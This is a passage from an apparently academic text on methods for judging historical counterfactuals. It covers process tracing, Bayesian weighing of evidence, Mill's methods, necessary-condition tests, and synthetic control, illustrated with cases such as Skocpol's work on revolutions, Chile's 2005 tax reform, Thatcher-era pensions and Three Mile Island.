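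Virmajoki makes a more radical objection, based on the interventionist account of causation. To find out whether C caused E, he says, we should stipulate that C was different, as if someone had changed it and nothing else, whether or not that could easily have happened. For example, when a barometer's reading drops because the air pressure drops, a storm is likely to follow, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. To test whether barometers cause storms, we have to imagine somebody moving the needle by hand, even if that is much less likely than a natural fall in pressure. A historian who looks for the most plausible way to change C may end up studying the effects of whatever would have changed it, rather than the effects of C itself.

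Reiss describes a real case in which Yuen Foong Khong asked what would have happened if Britain had stood up to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Because Neville Chamberlain was too committed to appeasement to do this, Khong considered other possible prime ministers, including Winston Churchill. But Chamberlain was also partly responsible for Britain's slow rearmament, so the country would probably have been better armed under Churchill. If Hitler had then backed down, we could not tell whether he did so because of Britain's firmness or its weapons.

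Virmajoki is right about this danger, but a stipulated change still has to be described. Hitler knew who the British hawks were, and a threat from one of them would have meant more to him than the same words from Chamberlain, just as different ways of sparing the archduke would have left Vienna in different moods. Stipulating only a "firm Britain" leaves out who was in charge, which Hitler would have wanted to know. People who call an event pivotal are also often claiming that history could easily have gone another way, and that part of the claim requires a plausible antecedent. Reiss adds that if a firmer policy was possible only together with rearmament, someone judging the policy may not care which of the two would have changed the outcome.

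Virmajoki also argues that scholars have spent too much effort on choosing antecedents and too little on tracking what follows from them. The Iraq debate supports him, since Harvey's critics accepted his Florida ballots but disputed everything that came after. Some consequences are easy to track. A historian can often read an article to find out whether it would exist without an earlier one. Other cases need data and a contested generalisation. To say whether a scientific idea would have won acceptance in a younger community, one needs the ages of its members and some reason to believe the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths triumph when their opponents die. The hardest cases involve many effects, each with effects of its own, and require more generalisations than anyone can justify.

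## Evidence left inside the case

Some of the records a real case leaves behind bear directly on what would have happened without an event, and they can be used alongside generalisations about how people and governments behave. Suppose a driver dies in a crash at a crossroads in a small town, and six months later the council puts up traffic lights there. Residents say the town would have no lights without the crash. The council's minutes, letters and budgets, and its members' memories, could all help to decide whether the residents are right.

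Political scientists use the term process tracing for testing a causal claim about one case with evidence from inside that case. According to Dowding's *Process Tracing*, Alexander George brought the term into political science from cognitive psychology in 1979. Much of the method is working out how much weight each piece of evidence deserves.

### Four tests

Van Evera (1997), in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, sorts evidence by two properties of the prediction it tests. A prediction is certain if it must come true whenever the hypothesis is true. It is unique if no other known explanation predicts the same thing. Both properties are matters of degree, and combining them gives four tests.

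A hoop test has high certainty and little uniqueness. A murder suspect who was out of the state on the day of the killing is innocent, but many innocent people were in the state too. A smoking-gun test has high uniqueness and little certainty. Someone holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is almost certainly guilty, but a suspect nobody saw with a gun may also be guilty. A doubly decisive test has both properties, as when a bank's security camera films the robbers' faces. A straw-in-the-wind test has neither. If Hitler ordered the Holocaust, one would expect to find a written order, but historians have found none and still agree that he ordered it. Van Evera regrets that most predictions scholars work with are straws in the wind.

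Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, finds a hoop test in Theda Skocpol's study of revolutions. Skocpol claims that peasant communities were strong in eighteenth-century France and weak in nineteenth-century Prussia, east of the river Elbe. A strong peasant community needs some land and some freedom from landlords and officials. Prussian peasants had tiny plots at most, and the landowning Junkers supervised them closely, so the hypothesis that their communities were strong fails the test. French peasants held a good deal of land and ran their villages without supervision by royal officials, so the same hypothesis passes for France, though passing does not prove it. Mahoney's example of a smoking-gun test concerns whether the French peasant revolts happened. They left a vast number of sources that could not exist if they had not.

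Historians who agree about the evidence can still disagree about which test it belongs to. Some believe that American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 with Spain because they wanted the Philippines. The leaders' diaries, private letters and official papers contain no mention of such a plot. Critics say the theory therefore fails a hoop test, but defenders reply that competent conspirators do not write things down, which would make the lack of any mention only a straw in the wind. Dowding adds that published case studies seldom set out their evidence test by test, so readers often have to work out how much each piece is supposed to show.

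### Hard hoops and easy smoking guns

Methodologists usually say that passing a hoop test only slightly supports a hypothesis and that failing a smoking-gun test only slightly weakens it. Mahoney argues that both effects depend on how common the evidence is in general. His examples come from Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's work on the Indian state of Kerala. If women in Kerala have high status, they should be reasonably literate and long-lived. They are, and few other Indian states could have passed this hoop test when Drèze and Sen were writing, so passing it is strong support for the hypothesis. Drèze and Sen also considered whether people in Kerala ate too little. Widespread severe undernutrition would have confirmed that they did, but Kerala had comparatively little of it, although it was common elsewhere in India. A true hypothesis would probably have passed such an easy smoking-gun test,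 so failing it is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone has found evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability that the hypothesis is true before anyone looks at the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the prior is 0.5, it cancels out, and the updated probability is P(E | H) / (P(E | H) + P(E | not H)). For example, suppose a true hypothesis passes a hoop test 95 per cent of the time and a false one passes 60 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the hypothesis is true is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6), or 0.61. After a failure, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4), or 0.11. The table gives the same calculation for the other tests, with invented likelihoods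 and a prior of 0.5 throughout.

| Test | Chance of passing if true | Chance of passing if false | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Hard hoop | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Easy smoking gun | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

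A hoop test becomes harder as false hypotheses pass it less often, and a smoking-gun test becomes easier as true hypotheses pass it more often. Either change brings the test closer to being doubly decisive, so the four types of test differ in degree.

Mahoney also notes that several weak tests can add up to strong support. Five of the straws in the table, all pointing the same way, would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.88 if each were independent of the others. But if an official tells an interviewer the same story that a newspaper printed seven months earlier, he may have read it there, in which case the two accounts together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

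### Putting numbers on the evidence

The warning about the newspaper comes from Fairfield and Charman (2017). In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, they would drop the four tests and weigh each piece of evidence with Bayes' rule instead. They also object to comparing a hypothesis with its bare negation. Suppose the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse who might have planted it. "Somebody else did it" covers both possibilities, so nobody can say how likely the glove would be if that were true. The analyst has to name the rival hypotheses and compare the original with each in turn.

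Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, the unit engineers use for loudness, because people judge sensations by ratios. The weight is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two likelihoods. Evidence that is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival weighs about 3 decibels, evidence ten times as likely weighs 10, and evidence a thousand times as likely weighs 30. They suggest a threshold of about 30 decibels for decisive evidence. By that standard, the smoking gun in the table, at 10 decibels, is a good clue but far from decisive.

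Their worked example is a Chilean tax reform of 2005, which abolished a subsidy that mainly benefited the rich. The right-wing opposition had resisted abolishing it for years. During that year's presidential campaign, the opposition's candidate blamed the government for inequality, and the president publicly challenged the opposition to prove its concern by voting against the subsidy. Fairfield argues that this challenge forced the opposition to accept the reform. One rival explanation is that Chile's party system encourages compromise. Another is that fewer assets now qualified for the subsidy, so the opposition's wealthy supporters had less reason to defend it.

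Government informants told Fairfield that the coalition had discussed abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms and had dropped the idea every time because of resistance from the right. Fairfield and Charman count this as 30 decibels of evidence against the party-system explanation, because the same party system had existed each time. They count it as only 3 decibels against the explanation from shrinking assets, which also fits a long period of resistance followed by surrender. The former president told Fairfield that the subsidy "never would have been eliminated" if he had not taken the opposition candidate at his word. They count this and a similar remark by a finance official together as 10 decibels against each rival explanation.

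Decibels add, so the two pieces of evidence together count 40 decibels against the party system and 13 against the shrinking assets. If all three explanations start out equally likely, Fairfield's ends up with a probability of about 95 per cent. But a sceptic might think that a former president would claim the credit whatever had happened, and so value the interviews at 3 decibels instead of 10. The probability of Fairfield's explanation then falls to about 80 per cent, and there is nothing in the record to show which value is right.

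Fairfield and Charman admit that no procedure turns an interview into a number, whereas in physics a theory and a description of the instrument may determine the likelihoods. They warn that a figure can disguise vagueness with false precision, and that giving a range only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. The method is also laborious. Their analysis of this one reform is longer than the article it came from, which covered three other cases as well. Dowding thinks that without a systematic way to measure evidence, defending process tracing by appeal to Bayes is just using a metaphor. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, argues that the method's practice departs from its principles. Fairfield and Charman, with the political scientist Andrew Bennett, defended the method in *Understanding Bayesianism*. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports Macartan Humphreys's remark that Bayesian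 analysis makes transparent the judgements that researchers had to make anyway.

Humphreys's remark seems right. The 95 per cent figure deserves little trust, but the calculation shows that the dispute over the Chilean reform depends on the shrinking assets and on how much to believe the president, and that the party system needs little further study.

### Linking the event to the outcome

Evidence that the crash happened and that the lights went up does not show that the crash was the cause. Mahoney looks for an intermediate step, which he calls a mechanism, and asks how it relates to the event and the outcome. The procedure depends on the kind of cause. A claim that an event was necessary can be put to a hoop test and a smoking-gun test.

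The hoop test starts from a step that was enough by itself to produce the outcome. If the event was necessary for the outcome, it must also have been necessary for that step. Otherwise the step could have happened without the event and produced the outcome anyway. Skocpol claims that France would have had no peasant revolution in 1789 without strong village communities. Historians had already established that certain revolts against the lords, especially in the north and north-east, were enough to make a peasant revolution. Skocpol's claim therefore passes the test only if those revolts needed strong communities. She argues that they did, because village assemblies and organisations made them possible. The claim passes, but it could still be wrong, because a peasant revolution might have started in another way that did not depend on the villages. Passing is stronger evidence for the claim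 the closer these revolts came to being the only route to a peasant revolution.

The smoking-gun test starts from a step that was necessary for the outcome. If the event was necessary for that step, it was necessary for the outcome too. Mahoney's example is Barrington Moore's claim that England would not have become a parliamentary democracy without the enclosures of 1760 to 1832, in which landowners took land that villagers had farmed or grazed in common. The intermediate step is the disappearance of the traditional peasantry. Moore compares England with other countries to argue that no democracy could develop in that period alongside a powerful peasantry. Among his comparison cases, Germany and Japan became fascist, Russia and China became communist, and India stayed poor. He then uses English history to argue that the small peasant villages would have survived without the enclosures.

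We can infer that the first event in a chain was necessary for the last only if each event was necessary for the next. Suppose the council would not have held an emergency meeting without the crash, and it voted for the lights at that meeting. The meeting was enough to get the lights, but it was not necessary if the council would otherwise have voted for them at its ordinary spring session. In that case, the chain doesn't show whether the crash was necessary for the lights.

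In a test like Moore's, finding the intermediate step in the historical record adds no support. If a country must lose its peasantry to become a democracy, and England became one, then England must have lost its peasantry. The support comes entirely from the arguments that each link was necessary, and the argument that England needed the enclosures to lose its peasantry is still counterfactual. A critic could ask whether the factory towns would have drawn the peasants away anyway. Instead of asking whether England would have become a democracy without the enclosures, Moore asks whether it would have lost its peasantry without them. Mahoney considers this the method's main attraction, since links between events that are close together are often easier to judge.

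Another problem arises when the claims concern a single case. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Without the boulder she would not have ducked, and if she had not ducked she would have died. It doesn't follow that she would have died without the boulder, because the second claim is true only if the boulder is still coming, while the first is about what happens without it. Mahoney's rule avoids this problem if the step is necessary in every case of the relevant kind, as Moore claims for the loss of the peasantry. An analyst who knows only that the step mattered in the actual case must also ask whether it would still have mattered if the event had not happened.

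### Contributing without being necessary

Most traces are better at showing that an event played a part in an outcome than that it was necessary. Suppose the minutes of the council meeting show that the councillor who proposed the lights named the dead driver in her speech. The crash may have been necessary for the lights, it may have contributed although the town would have had them anyway, or it may have played no part. The probability of such a speech might be, say, 0.9 if the crash was necessary, 0.8 if it only contributed, and 0.05 if it played no part. If the three hypotheses start out equally probable, the speech changes their probabilities to about 51, 46 and 3 per cent. It is therefore close to a smoking gun for the claim that the crash mattered, but barely a straw in the wind for the claim that it was necessary.

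More evidence of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Letters from angry residents, a petition and a hurried order to the contractor would all help rule out the third hypothesis. But none of them would be surprising if the council had already meant to install the lights and the crash made it hurry.

Some methodologists have hoped that a sufficiently detailed record of the steps between cause and effect would settle whether the cause was necessary. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) calculates how far such a record could go. In its example, a perfect trial shows that a medicine raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy, but the trial does not settle whether she would have been healthy without it. The medicine may help one child in three and do nothing for the rest, in which case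 half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway. Or it may help two children in three and harm the third, in which case every healthy child who took it needed it. The probability that Ann needed it therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.

Dawid and colleagues then add ideal evidence about the steps. The medicine works through a single chain, experiments have measured the effect of each step on the next, and every step went as expected for Ann. With any number of similar steps, the lower limit rises only from 0.50 to 0.58 and the upper limit stays at 1, because each step that went as expected might have gone the same way without the one before it.

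Some chains are more informative. If Ann could only have got the medicine by prescription, and it cures every child who would otherwise be ill, then learning that she took it sets the probability that the prescription made her healthy at exactly two thirds. No chain of steps can raise the lower limit above that in this example, because she might have recovered without the medicine. Evidence that a step did not happen can be much more conclusive. If Ann never swallowed the medicine, the prescription did not make her healthy. Dawid and colleagues conclude that evidence about intermediate steps can support hoop tests but not smoking-gun tests.

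This result can be reconciled with that of Mahoney, whom Dawid and colleagues cite as an optimist about chains, because the two apply to different situations. Mahoney assumes in his smoking gun test that each link is strictly necessary. In the mathematics of Dawid and colleagues, if the outcome never happens without the event, the probability that the event was necessary is already 1, whatever we learn about the steps. Their result applies to the more usual situation, in which the outcome sometimes happens without the event and the question is whether it would have done so this time.

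They also show which steps are most worth checking. Suppose that in a row of 121 dominoes, the fall of each raises the chance that the next will fall from 0.005 to 0.995. If someone knocked over the first and the last is down, the probability that the first brought down the last is at least 0.461. Finding the second domino down raises this minimum only to 0.463, because it was already expected to be down. Finding the middle one down raises it to 0.501. For the traffic lights, this would mean spending less time on whether the council heard about the crash, which it obviously did, and more on a stage at which the proposal could easily have failed. Dawid and colleagues add that knowing the conditions under which a cause works usually helps more than knowing its steps, which is a reason to look at other cases.

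### Evidence about what would otherwise have happened

Some traces do bear on necessity, because they show what people were going to do before the event happened. The most useful are plans dated before the event. Suppose the council's files contain a scheme for lights at the crossroads, drawn up a year before the crash. The probability of finding such a scheme might be 0.1 if the crash was necessary and 0.5 if the lights were coming anyway. Finding it lowers the probability that the crash was necessary from 0.5 to 0.17. Failing to find it raises the probability only to 0.64, because the lights could have come without an early plan. The council could have thought of a scheme later, or another crash might have prompted one.

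The debate over 1914 includes a disputed trace of this kind. On 8 December 1912, Kaiser Wilhelm II met his military leaders in a meeting now called the "war council", which came to light only in the 1960s. Van Evera recounts that historians of the Fischer school see it as a sign that the German elite was plotting a major war. If they are right, Germany's leaders wanted a war eighteen months before the assassination at Sarajevo and might well have found another occasion for one. Their critics answer that the Kaiser often vented and said things he did not mean. If so, the meeting was about as likely to happen whether or not the assassination was necessary for the war, and it is weak evidence either way.

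An approved budget is better evidence than a plan, because people have already given up something else for it, and a signed contract is better still. The date and the amount also matter. If the money was set aside for lights in three years' time, or for a single warning sign, the crash may still have been necessary for the timing or size of the project.

Earlier rejections of the same option suggest that the event mattered. If the council had voted against lights at the same crossroads twice, most recently a month before the crash, something must have changed its mind. The Chilean informants' story about earlier tax reforms is evidence of this kind, and it has a common weakness. Repeated rejection shows that the old conditions would not have produced the outcome, but not that the event was the only new condition. The crash would look less important if the council had turned the lights down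 for lack of money and then received a government grant in the same month as the crash. Rejections are most convincing when they are recent and little else has changed since.

People also sometimes say what they would otherwise have done, as the former Chilean president did. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that he said it as the evidence, and asking how likely he would have been to say it under each hypothesis. A speaker who gains from the story, or who has had years to revise it, might say it whichever hypothesis is true. A letter that a council official wrote in the week before the crash, telling a resident that there were no plans for lights, is much stronger evidence, because the official could not have known what it would later be used to prove.

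Researchers can easily miss this kind of evidence because of what Dowding calls the honest detective's problem. Once the police have a prime suspect, it is efficient to look for evidence that would convict him, and they become less likely to find evidence against anyone else. A researcher who starts with the crash will search the council's files for mentions of it and find them. She has no reason to open the previous year's budget, which does not mention the crash, unless she has first asked what else could have led to the lights at the crossroads.

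## Comparison with other cases

Another way to judge whether a town would have got its traffic lights without a fatal crash is to look at towns that had no crash. Fearon holds that when nobody can run an experiment, comparing actual cases is the only alternative to imagining the case without the cause. His example is the claim that Soviet foreign policy resulted from Russia's position among the great powers rather than from its domestic politics. An analyst could argue that any Russian government, communist or not, would have made much the same choices, or she could compare other states in similar and different positions to see whether their policies varied with their position.

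Fearon shows that comparing real cases also depends on a counterfactual assumption, even though their outcomes are known. The assumption is that if the cases had differed in the proposed cause, the other influences on the outcome would not have differed systematically as a result. In the town example, a town without a crash must be one that would have been much the same in other ways if it had had a crash. This is false if crashes happen mostly at busy crossroads. A quiet town that had a crash would probably have been busier, and busy crossroads tend to get lights anyway. The lack of lights in quiet towns is then weak evidence of what a busy town would have done without its crash.

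An experimenter can make the assumption true, barring an unlucky draw, by choosing at random which cases receive the cause. Fearon adds that the other influences can differ between cases as long as they are unrelated to the proposed cause. Unlike an imagined case, a real one lets a researcher observe the result, but she can no longer stipulate that everything else is the same and can't be sure that it is.

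### Mill's methods

John Stuart Mill set out the classic rules for comparing cases in *A System of Logic* (1843). In his method of agreement, the researcher compares several cases with the same outcome and looks for the one other circumstance they share. If three towns with new traffic lights differ in size, wealth and ruling party but all had a fatal crash, the crash is the cause. In his method of difference, the researcher compares a case with the outcome and a case without it that are alike in every other respect but one. If two towns are alike except that one had a crash, and only that town got lights, the crash was the cause or an indispensable part of it.

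Both methods work by elimination. Sekhon (2004) explains in *Quality Meets Quantity* that they are valid only if the outcome has a single possible cause, that cause always produces it, and there are no measurement errors. Suppose a town can also get its lights through a government grant. If one town did, the method of agreement would rule out crashes as a cause, even though crashes had produced the lights in other towns.

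A chemist can use the method of difference by adding a substance to a mixture and leaving the rest alone, but historians can't do this with countries. According to Sekhon, many who claim to use the method are using what Mill called the indirect method of difference. They apply the method of agreement twice, once to cases with the outcome and once to cases without it. Mill considered this clearly inferior because nobody can be sure that the two groups differ in only one way.

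*Beyond Mill* (Seawright 2018) defines the effect of a cause on a single case as the difference between the outcome with the cause and the outcome without it. Only one of these outcomes ever happens. If one town had a crash and another didn't, the second can stand in for the missing outcome only if the first, without its crash, would have had exactly the same outcome as the second. Differences unrelated to crashes may balance out across a large group of towns, but they can't when there are only two.

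### What a counterexample refutes

With more cases, an analyst can sort them into a two-by-two table. These figures are for 100 invented towns over five years.

| | Fatal crash | No fatal crash |
|---|---|---|
| New traffic lights | 12 | 6 |
| No new lights | 8 | 74 |

Six of the 80 towns without a crash got lights, which refutes the claim that small towns never install lights unless somebody dies. It is much weaker evidence against the residents' claim that their own town would not have installed them without the crash. If their town was like those 80, it had only a 7.5 per cent chance of getting lights anyway, so the table as a whole supports their claim. If 50 of the 80 had installed lights, the claim would look doubtful.

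Mill was scathing about people who confused these two claims. In a passage Sekhon quotes, he says that those who ask how certain causes can have helped one country to prosper "when another has prospered without them" should go back and learn the elements of one of the easier physical sciences.

Methodologists disagree about which cases in such a table matter. Schneider and Rohlfing (2012) hold that a claim of necessity creates expectations only about cases that lack the condition. Such cases should exist, and none should have the outcome. An analyst can also start with the outcome, by collecting towns with new lights and checking whether each had a crash. *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (Dion 1998) defends choosing cases by their outcome when testing necessary conditions, although textbooks usually warn against the practice. It finds that five or six cases can be enough.

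To see how so few cases could be enough, suppose an analyst considers two possibilities equally likely, that a crash is necessary for a town to get lights and that only half of towns with lights had a crash. She then finds five towns with lights, all of which had a crash. This is certain if crashes are necessary and has a 1 in 32 chance if they are not, so the probability that they are necessary rises from 50 to 97 per cent. But the result depends on how common crashes would be if they were not necessary. If 90 per cent of towns with lights would have had one anyway, five towns raise the probability only to 63 per cent, and she would need 28 to reach 95 per cent.

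A condition that is present almost everywhere will pass such tests even if it is unimportant. All 18 towns with new lights have an electricity supply, but so do the 82 without them. To measure how trivial a necessary condition is, an analyst therefore has to count how many cases without the outcome had the condition anyway. Only 8 of those 82 towns had a crash, so a crash is a less trivial condition than an electricity supply.

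This is one reason to examine the whole table. Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, argues that every case contributes something if the researcher has defined the population carefully. Braumoeller and Goertz (2002), whose own test he had criticised, accepted in *Watching Your Posterior* that his method was a fundamental critique of the earlier procedures and welcomed its constructive spirit. The definition of the population matters because an analyst could otherwise add a thousand hamlets that have no crossroads, and therefore no crashes or lights. The crash would then seem to matter far more, although she would have learned nothing about towns that might have installed lights.

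### Conditions that come in degrees

Many conditions are matters of degree, and a table with two columns loses that information. Necessary Condition Analysis, a method used mostly in management research, starts from a plot with the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If a high level of the outcome requires a high level of the condition, no cases will appear in the upper left corner. The analyst draws a "ceiling line" along the edge of the empty corner and calculates an effect size:

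d = C / S

C is the area of the empty corner, and S is the whole area in which cases could appear. If a condition hardly restricts the outcome, the empty corner is small and the effect size is close to zero.

The worked example in *Summary of NCA* uses 48 relationships between companies and their suppliers to test the hypothesis that a detailed contract is necessary for innovation. The empty corner covers 2.89 of 15.40 units, so the effect size, d, is 0.19. A computer then shuffles the data thousands of times to estimate how often unrelated variables would leave such a large corner empty, which gives a p-value of 0.009. By the usual conventions, an effect size below 0.1 is too small to matter in practice, and a p-value above 0.05 means the corner could easily be empty by chance. The hypothesis also needs a theoretical justification.

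The method shows how much of the condition each level of the outcome requires. In the example, a relationship could reach the middle of the innovation range no matter how detailed its contract was. To reach 80 per cent of the innovation range, it needed a contract at about 47 per cent of the range of detail.

Two of the 48 relationships lie above the ceiling line, so "necessary" here allows a few exceptions. The corner could also be empty simply because ambitious projects take more words to describe, in which case a shorter contract would not have prevented any innovation.

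### Foreign threat and revolution

Some of Mahoney's process-tracing tests came from the sociologist Theda Skocpol's work on peasant communities. Skocpol also claimed, based on France, Russia and China, that foreign pressure, especially defeat in war or the threat of invasion, contributed to the outbreak of virtually every revolutionary crisis. The political scientist Barbara Geddes objected that Skocpol had chosen these countries because they had revolutions. Skocpol had no contrasting cases for foreign threat, although she used England, Prussia and Japan as contrasts when she discussed peasants and landowners.

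Geddes tested Skocpol's claim about foreign threats and revolution in nine Latin American countries that had the village autonomy and independent upper classes the theory also requires. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and was invaded or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow. Bolivia lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, as the theory predicts. But seven other defeats led to no revolution, and Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes judged that Skocpol would have reached a different conclusion if she had examined more cases.

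Sekhon replies that this depends on what Skocpol meant. Mexico and Nicaragua refute the claim that foreign threat is necessary for every revolution, and the seven defeats refute the claim that it is sufficient. Neither refutes the claim that foreign threat makes revolution more likely. Testing that claim requires comparing how often revolutions follow a defeat with how often they happen without one.

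The rate of revolution after a defeat is 1 in 8. Geddes's table does not give the rate without a defeat, because it lists the countries and periods with neither a defeat nor a revolution only as "all others". Sekhon estimated it by dividing the history since independence of the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table into 20-year periods. This gives about 34 periods with neither a defeat nor a revolution. Adding the revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua, which happened without a defeat, makes the rate 2 in 36, or 1 in 18. Including such periods from all nine countries lowers it to about 1 in 34. Revolutions were therefore at least twice as common after a defeat, and the data Geddes used against Skocpol slightly favour the weaker version of her claim.

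This support is very slight, however. Sekhon says it is not obvious how to test whether the difference is statistically significant, but a rough calculation is possible. If defeats made no difference and the three revolutions fell at random among the 44 periods in his first count, at least one would follow a defeat 46 per cent of the time. With the larger count, the figure is 28 per cent. Sekhon also warns that weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions, in which case the threat would not be the cause of the difference in rates.

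On the probabilistic reading, foreign threat only has to raise the chance of revolution, so a single exception matters little and the dispute is about rates and which countries are comparable. If foreign threat must instead be present in every revolution, the dispute is about whether Mexico and Nicaragua really count as exceptions, and the coding rules can decide it. For example, France lost Canada in 1763, 26 years before its revolution, so under a strict 20-year limit even Skocpol's main example could count as a revolution without a defeat.

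But Sekhon's reading also gives up most of what "necessary" means. A factor can double the chance of revolution even if most revolutions happen without it, as two of the three in the table did. *A simple multivariate test for asymmetric hypotheses* (2006) keeps more of the original idea by using statistical models in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Its examples come from research on electoral systems and the number of parties. Suppose a country needs permissive electoral rules to have many parties, but these rules do not create parties by themselves. Social diversity should then increase the number of parties where the rules are permissive and have little effect where they are not. The model can estimate both effects and allow for exceptions.

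### Assassins who missed

Chance sometimes provides comparisons close to an experiment. On 8 November 1939, Hitler left a beer hall in Munich thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Whether an assassin succeeds often depends on accidents like this. Countries whose leaders died in an attack should therefore be similar, on average, to countries whose leaders survived one. Countries where nobody tried would differ from both, since assassins are presumably more likely to strike in troubled times.

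Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected data on assassination attempts on all world leaders from 1875 to 2004 and compared what happened after successes and failures. A country whose autocrat died was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived. On average, these moves lasted. The killings also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

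This design comes closer to meeting Fearon's assumption than most comparisons of countries, because the accidents that save a leader have little to do with how ready his country is for democracy. But it estimates only an average effect. On balance, an autocrat's death changed the country's direction the next year in about one case in eight, so anyone who claims that an assassination made a particular country more democratic needs further evidence about that country.

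The result also compares successful attempts only with failed ones. A dictator who survives an attempt may respond by locking up his opponents, so some of the 13 points could come from failed attempts that made countries less free. Estimating what would have happened if nobody had tried to kill him requires a different comparison. Claims about Sarajevo have the same ambiguity, because Princip could have fired and missed or could have stayed at home. The study doesn't settle what the archduke's death did in 1914, since he was an heir rather than a head of government, and an effect on small conflicts doesn't explain how a world war starts.

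### A weighted average of other countries

Most events have no set of near misses to compare them with. *Contrasting and combining the historical counterfactual method and the synthetic control method* (Podestà and Madia, 2025) describes synthetic control, a technique for events that affected only one or a few places. It combines several other countries or regions, none of which has to be a close match on its own, into a weighted average that matches the affected place before the event. It then uses their later history to estimate what would have happened without the event.

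One of its best-known applications is to Proposition 99, a large tobacco control programme that took effect in California in January 1989. The economist Alberto Abadie and his colleagues collected annual cigarette sales per person in American states from 1970 to 2000, excluding states that had adopted large programmes of their own. They weighted the 38 remaining states so that their average matched California's sales up to 1988, as well as predictors of sales such as cigarette prices, incomes, the share of young people and beer consumption. Only Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah received any weight. Sales in this "synthetic California" stayed close to those in the real one for the 19 years before the programme. After 1989, sales fell much faster in the real California, and the gap is the estimated effect of the programme.

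Researchers use placebo tests to check whether such a gap could be due to chance. They repeat the procedure for places where the event did not happen, treating each one as if it had. If many of those places show equally large gaps, the original gap is weak evidence that the event had an effect.

Podestà and Madia apply the technique to the claim that British pensions would not have been cut severely if Margaret Thatcher had lost. They use an earlier analysis by Podestà, which compares Britain with a "synthetic Britain", a weighted average of other rich countries. This average matches the generosity of British pensions before 1979 and approximates Britain's unemployment, trade, income, share of people over 65, and relations between government, unions and employers. On the index he used, British pensions fell from 11.1 in 1979 to 10.2 in 1989, which undid much of the previous decade's growth,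 while pensions in the synthetic Britain became considerably more generous. Podestà excluded the United States because Ronald Reagan's government belonged to the same conservative movement as Thatcher's. Excluding other countries with right-wing governments did not change the results significantly, and placebo tests supported them.

Because the gap concerns the level of pensions rather than any particular decision, Podestà and Madia add a historical counterfactual about a 1986 reform, which allowed people to leave the state earnings-related scheme, or their employer's scheme, and save in a personal pension instead. The Conservatives' 1983 manifesto had been cautious about pensions, and the radical ideas came from Thatcher's advisers in the Number 10 Policy Unit. Before the government published its proposals, Labour leader Neil Kinnock announced that a Labour government would reverse any major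 change to the state scheme. Podestà and Madia conclude that Thatcher's government was necessary for the reform but not sufficient.

Their conclusion is plausible, but one of their arguments for it is mistaken. They say Labour would never have set up the Policy Unit, although Harold Wilson's Labour government created it in 1974. Its staff and their proposals did depend on Thatcher. Kinnock's announcement is better evidence, but opposition leaders sometimes make promises they would not keep in office.

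Podestà and Madia also count a Conservative victory as the event, rather than Thatcher's leadership, so their result doesn't show that pensions would have been safe under another Conservative leader. Synthetic control can't separate the effects of the 1979 and 1983 elections, because by 1983 Britain had already had four years of Thatcher. The gap also includes the effects of anything else that set Britain apart after 1979.

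Synthetic control works only if the outcome can be measured over many years and a weighted average of other cases can reproduce its course before the event. Podestà and Madia explain that it would not help with Harvey's question about President Gore and Iraq because American military spending was already higher than that of any possible comparison country, so no weighted average of those countries could match it.

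### A decline that began before the accident

Data from the years before an event are useful even without a synthetic comparison. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities ordered no new reactors for the rest of the century, and people often say that the accident ended nuclear power station construction in the United States. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* gives the number of reactors ordered each year.

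| Year | Reactors ordered |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 |
| 1971 | 21 |
| 1972 | 38 |
| 1973 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 |
| 1975 | 4 |
| 1976 | 3 |
| 1977 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 |
| 1979 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 |

Utilities ordered 41 reactors in the five years before the accident, about eight a year, and then stopped. But 28 of those orders date from 1974, so comparing only those five years with the years after the accident would overstate its effect. Orders had already fallen by more than 90 per cent between 1973 and 1975, after higher oil prices slowed the growth in demand for electricity and borrowing became more expensive. The accident was clearly not necessary for that fall. At most, it can account for the loss of the three or so orders a year that remained.

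A before-and-after comparison is a version of Mill's method of difference in which one country serves as both cases. It fails here because the United States changed in many ways between 1974 and 1980 besides having a nuclear accident.

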